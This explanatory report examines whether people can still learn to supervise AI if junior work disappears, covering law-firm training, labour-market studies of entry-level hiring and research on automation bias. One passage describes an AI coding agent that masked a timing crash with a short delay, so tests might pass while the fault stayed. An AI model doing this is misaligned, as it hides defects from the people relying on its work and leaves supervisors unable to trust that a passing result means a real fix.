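# Does supervising AI require expertise built through hands-on junior work?

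## What is the worry about losing junior work?

In many professions, people become experts by starting with routine work that a senior colleague checks. Junior lawyers review contracts, new programmers fix small bugs, and doctors in training stitch up incisions. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, but they make mistakes, so their users depend on experienced people to notice when something has gone wrong. The worry is that if beginners no longer do the routine work, too few of them may become experts who can tell when an AI is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry about automation in 1983, warning that operators who only watch a machine lose the skill they need when it fails.

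### A junior lawyer and three hundred contracts

Suppose one company is buying another that has three hundred contracts with suppliers and customers. The buyer's lawyers need to know, for example, whether a large customer can end its contract if the company is sold, and whether the company has promised anyone exclusivity. A first-year associate, the firm's most junior lawyer, reads the contracts one by one, notes anything unusual and gives the notes to a partner, who corrects them.

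Law firms earn money from junior associates' work. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, says firms bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. He assumes 2,000 billable hours a year, which would bring in $800,000 to $1.2 million, enough to cover the associate's salary and repay the firm for training someone who may later leave for a rival. The associate also learns during those hours. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, likewise says in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always been for both billing and learning.

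The value of this work to the associate is harder to price. After two hundred contracts, an associate knows what a normal termination clause looks like and notices an odd one. *The training crisis*, by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, gives the example of a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when something beyond its control interferes. The wording may be fine in general but wrong for a particular deal, country or counterparty. Roberts and Wilkins say lawyers learn to see this by drafting hundreds of clauses, watching negotiations, and having a partner criticize their drafts in detail and explain the problems. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. The partner can point to the bad clause but may struggle to write a rule that would let a beginner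 find the next one.

A former junior litigator writing in the ABA Journal remembers the hours spent searching boxes of paper documents as tedious at best, but says that this search gives lawyers the facts they use to build a case.

Now an AI tool does the first review of the three hundred contracts and, within minutes, produces a table of clauses that need attention. The client will not pay for weeks of an associate's time, so the partner checks the table alone. At first little seems to change, because the partner has read thousands of contracts. For example, the tool might miss that one supply agreement requires the supplier's consent to the sale. The agreement has no clause on a change of owner, but its definition of "assignment", forty pages earlier, includes a merger. The partner has seen this before and looks for it. An associate who has only ever read the tool's tables has no particular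 reason to look, and in fifteen years, when the partner has retired, that associate will have the partner's job.

The associate used to do hands-on junior work, the routine tasks that beginners carry out themselves with a senior colleague overseeing them, such as first drafts, simple code or minor procedures. The partner going through the table is supervising AI, which means setting the system's task, checking its work, finding and diagnosing errors, and then correcting the work, redoing it or stopping it.

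Medical educators distinguish losing a skill, or "deskilling", from never acquiring it, or "never-skilling" (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*). A partner who stops reading contracts may suffer the first. The associate suffers the second, which is arguably worse because someone who never learned a skill can't regain it through practice and may not know what is missing. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, suggests how never-skilling might happen in diagnosis. Doctors carry mental patterns of how each disease usually presents, and they form new ones by working out for themselves what sets an unfamiliar case apart. If AI works this out for them, the pattern may never form. The danger may be greatest in ambiguous cases, where doctors rely on AI most. Greengrass offers this as a hypothesis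 for testing.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the worry is an argument with five premises:

1. AI will need human supervisors for years to come.
2. Catching its errors takes expertise in the field.
3. That expertise comes only from hands-on junior work.
4. AI is removing that work.
5. No one will supply a substitute.

The conclusion is a future shortage of competent supervisors. Commentary often jumps to it directly from the disappearance of junior work, leaving out the many steps in between that the law firm example shows.

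If contract-review tools became so reliable that checking them was a waste of time, the associate's lack of training wouldn't harm the client. There might be other reasons to regret the change, but there would be no shortage of supervisors. Firms could also hire supervisors easily if the tools still needed checking but the checking took no legal expertise. Perhaps a careful clerk with a checklist could compare each entry in the table with the contract, or could run a second AI system and look into every disagreement. People who had never drafted a clause could then do the job just as well.

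Suppose instead that only a good lawyer can catch the tool's errors. Lawyers might still become good without doing the first review themselves, by learning in law school, working on simulated deals, or correcting the tool's tables alongside a partner. In that case, the profession could lose the first review and still train lawyers who can catch the errors.

The claim that AI is removing junior work can mean that it removes jobs, or that it removes tasks while the jobs remain. If a firm stops hiring first-years, it has nobody to train. If it hires as many as ever but has them pass along the tool's output, they don't learn to read contracts, and you couldn't tell from payroll figures. Soundararajan points out in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* that once AI does junior tasks better than juniors do, senior staff may simply stop delegating, leaving juniors employed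 but with no work to do.

Even under these conditions, the firm could prevent the shortage by training associates through exercises. They would review by hand a set of contracts that the tool has already reviewed, and a partner would mark the results. No client would pay for this, so the firm, a regulator or a government would have to.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of holding. That figure is only illustrative, and the premises are not independent. As AI gets better at reviewing contracts, it takes over more junior work and its output needs less checking, so the same progress makes the loss of junior work more likely and a long-term need for supervisors less likely. The argument applies most naturally to a period in which AI is good enough to replace the associate but still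 needs the partner to check its work. The length of that period matters a great deal, because today's partners learned their trade by doing junior work, and the shortage would appear only as they retire.

### The only route, the best route, or the route that pays for itself

People state the third premise most loosely. "Expertise comes from hands-on junior work" can mean that nothing else produces expertise, that other training produces it less well, or that someone would have to pay for other training.

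Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, comes closest to saying that hands-on junior work is the only route to expertise. *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* accepts that books, courses and practice exercises let a person start, but argues that most people learn to do the work under pressure only beside an expert. Its main example is a surgical resident. In open surgery, the resident leads much of a two-hour operation, with the attending surgeon's hands next to hers. In robotic surgery, the attending can manage alone, and the resident is lucky to operate for more than fifteen minutes out of four hours. Her chief of surgery tells Beane that "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor." Beane regards taking part in real work with someone better, at a level that stretches the learner, as indispensable.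 This overlaps with routine work but is not the same thing. For example, an associate who reviews three hundred contracts alone does plenty of routine work but gets very little of this kind of experience.

On the weaker reading, hands-on work is the best teacher, but other kinds of training can substitute if necessary. A lawyer who had learned on simulated deals might be slower than the partner to suspect a problem with the definition of "assignment", but might still catch most of the tool's mistakes. Whether there is a shortage of supervisors then depends on how good they have to be, which hardly matters if hands-on work is the only way to learn.

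The last reading is about who pays for training, not how people learn. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, start from the observation that juniors do menial tasks in exchange for training. Contract review may be a mediocre way to teach judgment, but a client pays for it. A firm that paid for a better course itself might lose the graduate to a competitor. On this view, a good alternative could exist and go unused.

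These readings need different evidence and different remedies. An experiment showing that simulation teaches contract review as well as practice does would refute the claim that hands-on work is the only route to expertise, but it wouldn't affect the claim about money. If hands-on work is the only route, juniors would have to keep doing the old work as practice after it has lost its commercial use. If the problem is money, almost any decent training would do, and the remaining question is whether anyone will pay for it.

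### Who presses the worry, and who doubts it

Besides Beane and Garicano, the best-known person to raise this worry is Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. In Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, Kinder argues that employers who stop offering entry-level roles cut off the path to senior expertise. But Kinder does not think the routine tasks are essential. Junior lawyers could instead learn by shadowing negotiations and practising courtroom arguments, as medical residents learn by treating patients under supervision, if someone pays for it.

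Software engineers also worry about this. Russinovich and Hanselman, in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, describe an AI coding agent faced with a program that crashed because two parts of it were running in an unlucky order. The agent inserted a short delay, which might stop the crash from appearing in tests but left the fault in place. A beginner could easily accept the repair, and it took an engineer who understood how such programs coordinate their parts to see the problem. The concern is widespread among lawyers too. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation*, 72% of 873 UK lawyers surveyed for the legal publisher LexisNexis feared that juniors who use AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning. The survey measured lawyers' opinions and did not test anyone's reasoning. Some of the people involved also have a stake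 in the answer. Beane, for example, has founded a company that helps organisations measure whether AI is building or eroding their workers' skills, as Korte (2026) reports in *The cost of moving fast*.

People who doubt this worry reject different premises behind it. Some think the need for human supervisors will pass. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Several worried that supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode, which the company calls a "paradox of supervision." Others were unconcerned, and one expected AI to "end up doing everything" in the long run, which would eliminate both the need for human supervisors and the engineer's job.

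Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, partly doubt that supervising requires field expertise. They observe that many people already supervise work they could not do themselves, and they describe a separate skill of directing AI systems and judging the results. But they think this skill still depends on judgment formed through experience, and they fear that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs where people get that experience.

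Most of the dissent in law is about what junior work teaches. Martin (2026), in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers*, considers much of it busy work presented as training, and expects juniors to learn by checking and managing AI systems instead. A speaker in Legal Futures' *What AI means for how we develop the next generation of lawyers* says that another round of due diligence, the kind of contract review described above, never made anyone a great lawyer, and that the lessons came from seniors who explained why something mattered. Jordan Teague, a law-firm founder, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026) that nobody designed the old system to produce judgment reliably, and that juniors learned when a busy partner happened to have time for them.

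Even people who are worried disagree about whether AI is removing junior work. Kinder concedes that labour-market evidence does not yet settle the question. Nitzan Shafir (2026) reports in *Because of AI*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, that half of Israel's large law firms expect to hire fewer trainees in the coming March round because of AI tools, a cut of dozens of posts in total. Tiffany Tucker, who runs career development at the University of Houston's law school, told Axios that AI may create new legal jobs instead of eliminating entry-level ones.

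Several proposals would replace the training that junior work provides. Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to pair each experienced engineer with three to five beginners and accept that the beginners will slow things down at first. Teague would have firms run simulations and reviews of past decisions, and Runyon, in *How AI simulation could reshape legal training and education*, would use AI to run the simulations. All of these require money or senior people's time. Luis Rayo, Garicano's co-author, sees a way firms might still find the investment worthwhile. In Kellogg Insight (2026), he notes that AI raises both the value of what a well-trained associate can do and the value of what a firm can get without an associate, and that the future of the apprenticeship depends on which grows faster.

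## Are entry-level jobs disappearing where AI is used most?

The claim that AI is removing junior work has the most data behind it of the five premises. In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it has grown in other occupations and among older workers. The gap was still widening in mid-2026. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, because interest rates, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic affected many of the same jobs around the same time.

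### The payroll records

Much of the debate depends on payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists, uses these records to track a fixed set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The study was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. Its sample leans towards large firms, and few have under ten staff.

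An occupation counts as AI-exposed if an index shows that current AI can do, or is used for, many of its tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use two indices. For the first, GPT-4 rated how easily a language model could automate each task. The second, the Anthropic Economic Index, tracks what people ask Claude to do, and separates requests that hand a task over from requests for help with it. The economists then rank occupations by exposure and divide them into fifths. Software developers are near the top, and cleaners and manual labourers are near the bottom. Neither index records whether a particular employer uses AI.

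The first of their six findings is that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The second finding is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

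The 19% shortfall combines a fall of about 11% in young workers' jobs in the exposed occupations with growth in less exposed ones. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of these workers in 2022, so the fall alone would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6%. The total fell by only 1.9% because gains in less exposed work made up most of the loss.

### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

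The third finding is that the gap has kept growing, but the published headline figures are a poor guide to how fast. The first version of the study gave a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version gave 16%. These two figures and the 19% were not all measured the same way.

The 13% and 16% came from a regression that adjusts for changes affecting a whole firm. Suppose a software company loses customers and cuts hiring everywhere. A plain count would show fewer young programmers, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The regression compares young people in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a firm-wide cutback doesn't affect the result. The 19% shortfall in June 2026 is not adjusted this way; the comparable figure for July 2025 was 15%.

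The adjusted estimate has become less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones, then reran the regression under the original rules for choosing firms. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now less than half what they first reported and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth has held up, at 10% to 12%. With looser rules that keep more firms in the sample, both fifths show significant declines, of roughly 7% and 11%. The estimates still show declines, but citing the 19% as a like-for-like update of the 13% hides the weaker result.

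### Fewer hires, and in which jobs

The fourth finding is that reduced hiring, rather than more dismissals, explains the gap in young workers' employment. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This matters for the supply of future experts because a young worker who isn't hired misses the practice that a third-year associate has had before losing a job.

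The fifth finding is that employment trends differ depending on whether AI mostly replaces a worker's effort or complements it. Where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, young workers have lost ground. Occupations one standard deviation higher in this kind of use had employment growth about ten percentage points weaker for 22- to 25-year-olds, about four points weaker for those in their late twenties, and less than one point weaker for workers over 40. Where people mostly use Claude as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because any explanation based on the general state of the economy would have to account for both the age pattern and the difference by type of use.

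The sixth is that base pay has hardly moved. Employers seem to be adjusting how many young people they hire rather than their pay, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of earnings in some jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners suffer more than their seniors because AI is good at codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and poor at tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. To test this explanation, they had an AI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The Dallas Fed found a similar pattern in pay, with wages rising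 in AI-exposed occupations that place a high value on experience.

If this account is right, employers increasingly want what people used to learn in junior jobs, while offering fewer of those jobs. But the evidence is thin. The result for young workers disappears once the economists adjust for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, although the result for experienced workers holds.

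### Where the authors themselves are cautious

In their summary of the revision (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they "cannot yet answer" definitively whether AI is behind the changes. They give several reasons, some of them serious.

During the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. A return to normal can't explain the other 17, which took the most exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

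Controlling for education weakens the result more than any other control the economists tried. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 points between the most and least exposed fifths. After controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference is about 9 points and only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, it drops from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible explanation is that something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The other is that a degree mostly certifies codified knowledge, so controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. The economists can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and they treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

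Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was also about 13 points at ADP's client firms, but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and that smaller gap was not clearly different from zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where junior lawyers and programmers work, the two sources nearly match, at 23 and 21 points. The survey is therefore less reassuring than its overall figure suggests. For the economy as a whole, though, 19% is probably too high.

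### Other American data

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records that link employers to their workers. These cover far more of the economy than one payroll company does, but they identify a worker's industry, not occupation, so Tucker compared industries within states by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hires dropped immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because fewer young workers were employed, so the same number of hires made up a larger share. Tucker also found some signs that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

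Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied people starting new jobs. According to The Intellectualist's *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (2026), entry into the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen about 14% since 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds, without the wave of layoffs many people expected. Anthropic sells AI, but it has little obvious reason to exaggerate this harm.

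The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, where Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues studied the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, people should be leaving the occupations most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers describe 33 months of broad stability after ChatGPT's release. The shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, according to Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, and exposure to AI had no visible connection with employment or unemployment. The lab's later updates showed the same pattern, as Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*.

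This conflicts with the payroll study less than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in that group is about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would barely change a measure of the whole workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no general displacement. A profession can hire far fewer beginners for several years before its total size changes much, and by then the people it didn't hire would have been mid-career.

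Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a comparison of each local industry with the same industry in other states. The local industries more exposed to AI had made substantial gains, but an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

Exposure indexes describe what AI could do in an occupation or what people use it for, but not which employers have adopted it. If AI is causing the decline, those employers should be cutting entry-level jobs the most. Two large studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

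*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used online résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, as 10,433 had by March 2025. It then compared changes in employment at adopters with changes at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. Junior employment moved in parallel at the two groups from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. As in the payroll data, the decline came mostly from slower hiring and was steeper in occupations more exposed to AI.

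The study compares juniors with seniors inside the same firm, so a bad year for the firm cannot produce the result by itself. It also aligns firms by the date of their first AI advertisement and finds no difference in junior employment in the two years before it. But adopters make up only 3.7% of the firms and are much larger than average, with about 16% of total employment.

Junior employment also began to fall oddly soon, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have given it much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline may be temporary.

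In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark. They covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including law, accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay up to December 2024. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

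Early-career workers held about 8% of jobs in these occupations, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points after October 2022. By the study's estimate, encouraging chatbot use could have lowered the share at a workplace by at most a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, so the effect across all workplaces would be at most about 0.14 points. On these figures, chatbot adoption explains less than a quarter of the Danish decline, and possibly none of it.

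The two studies define adoption very differently. A Danish employer that tells staff they may use ChatGPT has done much less than an American one that recruits a specialist to rebuild its work around AI. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks with little help. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that ordinary chatbot use did not cause beginners to lose their jobs in the first two years, but much weaker evidence about the systems firms use now.

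Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss some of AI's effect on hiring. If employers everywhere hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, firms that don't use AI will cut junior posts too, and the comparison will show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the overall decline. Beginners lose the chance to learn a trade on the job whether AI has taken over the work or employers only expect it to.

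### Interest rates and other suspects

The main rival explanation is that borrowing became expensive, which tends to make firms put off hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, in what became the sharpest tightening in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, consider the rate increases the most plausible reason for the pattern in the payroll data.

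The timing supports their case. The newsletter post *AI and jobs* points out that advertisements for jobs in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and had been falling for about six months when ChatGPT appeared. The Harvard economist David Deming makes the same observation about junior hiring in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), and concludes that "it's something else." ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline.

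Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, suffers badly when rates rise but has little exposure to AI. In the August revision, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 17.8 points, compared with 17.9 without the control. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The measure also doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

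In the same reply, the authors concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024. When they adjusted for what was happening to each firm as a whole, the decline became significant only in 2024. Tucker used a different method and estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025.

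Interest rates therefore probably explain some of what happened in 2022 and 2023. They don't explain what came later well, because rates levelled off and then fell while the gap kept widening for young workers. People who date the problem from the launch of ChatGPT and people who dismiss AI as a cause because hiring fell before the launch both put too much weight on what happened in 2022.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and employers may find young staff less attractive when nobody can teach them in person. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on their payroll records, the link to AI became stronger and the link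 to remote work faded. Nobody has yet explained why the two datasets give opposite results.

A third possibility is that employers aren't hiring much. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the low hiring rate across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. People who already have jobs can stay in them when hiring is slow, but new graduates have to find one. Slow hiring probably explains much of the trouble graduates are having. It doesn't explain as well why young people in exposed occupations have fared so much worse than those in other work, since both groups need someone to hire them. Graduates tend to start work later, so exposed occupations depend more on new hires aged 22 to 25, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

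### Graduate unemployment

Graduate unemployment can be a misleading measure of AI's effect on beginners, though news reports often use it as one. *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) reported that the rate for recent US graduates was 5.6% in May 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers, and that the two had been nearly equal four years earlier. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis from Indiana University, attributes the trend less to struggling graduates than to a long-term change in how many young people without degrees are working or looking for work, and finds that the timing does not fit AI as the cause.

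In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026), Fairlie and Wu reasoned that if AI were shutting graduates out, the effect should show in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI was finally common in offices. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found no jump in unemployment among 22- to 25-year-old graduates in June, July or August compared with earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

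That counts against predictions of a collapse in graduate employment, but it doesn't show that training posts are safe. A graduate who fails to become a junior analyst and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed in unemployment figures. The payroll data are consistent with some of this, since young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI. But there is no sign of a large shift into jobs below graduate level. EPI notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen only slightly in three years, and remains lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

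Conditions may be much worse in some fields and places. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, reports a severe drop in entry-level openings for computer science graduates in New York City. But job advertisements are an imperfect measure, partly because AI makes them so easy to write that some employers post openings they have little intention of filling.

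### What happens to the juniors who are hired

All of these studies count people, which doesn't show whether juniors still get to practise. A law firm that hires half as many associates but has each one read contracts beside a partner may even produce more good lawyers than a firm that hires as many as before and leaves the reading to AI.

There is only a little evidence on how the tasks in junior jobs are changing. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched a sample of job advertisements to a standard list of work tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior posts at firms that had adopted AI, with no similar change for senior posts. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs, which would be expected if AI were freeing juniors to do more demanding work. Advertisements describe work loosely, and new employees may end up doing something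 quite different, but this evidence suggests that some beginners are losing routine practice without getting harder work in its place.

In their Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks. At workplaces that promoted the tools, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, including reviewing the quality of AI output. Some workers are already supervising AI as part of their jobs, but the survey does not establish whether these workers had first learned to do the work themselves or whether they catch the errors.

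## Does catching an AI's errors take expertise in the field?

It depends mostly on how hard the work is to check. If a program can test whether the work is right, someone with little knowledge of the field can catch many errors, although an expert still has to check that the test measures the right thing. If checking means working through the whole problem again, experts reject wrong AI output more often than novices do, but they still accept a lot of it and sometimes reject correct output.

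### The steps of supervision

A supervisor first has to specify the task. In the example of the company with three hundred contracts, the partner tells the tool what to look for. If a person asks only for clauses on a change of owner, the tool may not report the definition of "assignment" that includes a merger, and the person won't know to ask about it.

A clerk who checks an AI's table of contract terms against the contracts will catch an entry that gives the wrong date or quotes a clause that doesn't exist. The clerk is much less likely to notice an omission, because there is no entry to check. To notice one, the clerk needs some idea of what a complete table would contain.

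Diagnosing an error means finding out why it happened, and so where else it might have happened. If the tool missed one consent requirement because it was in a definition, it may have missed others in definitions too, whereas a badly scanned page affects only one contract. A beginner would have failed at this step with Russinovich and Hanselman's coding agent, which hid a timing fault by inserting a short delay.

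Correcting or redoing an AI's work takes about as much skill as doing the work yourself, but stopping the AI often takes less. Anyone with the authority can switch off a tool that is producing nonsense. Stopping it is harder when the warning signs are subtle or when stopping is dangerous, such as halfway through an operation.

Only some of these steps in supervising AI take expertise, and how many depends on the work. A firm could divide the steps among several people, with a lawyer specifying the task and a clerk comparing entries.

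### Work that is cheap to check

Software with good tests is the standard example of work in which a non-expert can catch errors. A test runs the program on an input with a known right answer and checks whether the output matches it. A manager who can't read code can see that three tests out of four hundred have failed. But a programmer had to write those tests, and a program can pass them all and still fail in a way the programmer never considered.

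Ordinary tests often miss security flaws, because a program that stores passwords works just as well for its users whether or not a thief can read the passwords. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on using AI to repair security flaws, therefore checks each repair both with ordinary tests and by trying to attack the program. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the reports of two widely used automatic scanners with code already known to be safe or vulnerable, and the results raised doubts about relying on scanners without expert feedback.

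Mathematics now has an even stronger check. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems, and many of the proofs came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. An expert still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they match what mathematicians meant, because small details can change the meaning. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers. A statement involving subtraction could therefore look like a hard conjecture but actually be an easier one, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Checking the statement usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

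Checking that isn't automatic can also be quick. When AI marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, a radiologist still has to look at that area, but this takes much less time than a full second reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

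### Work that has to be done again to be checked

A diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image. A language model might produce a confident diagnosis of a rare autoimmune disease for a patient with fever and joint pain. To check this, the doctor has to weigh the same symptoms and test results against the same alternative diagnoses. Sánchez suggests that this may be why access to a very capable model does not always help doctors.

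In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who used it gained little from advice that was better than their own. The trial did not test why. They may have prompted the model badly, dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or been unable to tell when to believe it.

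Some work is hard to check even afterwards. If an AI recommends settling a lawsuit and the client settles, nobody finds out what a court would have decided. A software design can work perfectly at release and cause trouble two years later, when adding a feature requires rewriting half the system. In both cases, checking the work depends mostly on the supervisor's own judgment.

People also check less when checking is more work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took a little extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

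### How experts and novices do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for that evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes one strict way to measure it, which is to count the cases where a person first gave the right answer and then changed it to match a wrong suggestion.

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of experts and novices in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

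| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong AI suggestion, but even they gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. When the AI was right, the three experience groups performed almost the same. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would see little reason to pay for a senior radiologist.

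The experiment probably overstates the problem in practice. Its AI was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But a study of blood diseases found that good AI advice can hide differences in expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience each diagnosed five cases. Consultants did significantly better than recent trainees at first, but after everyone saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. With only seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

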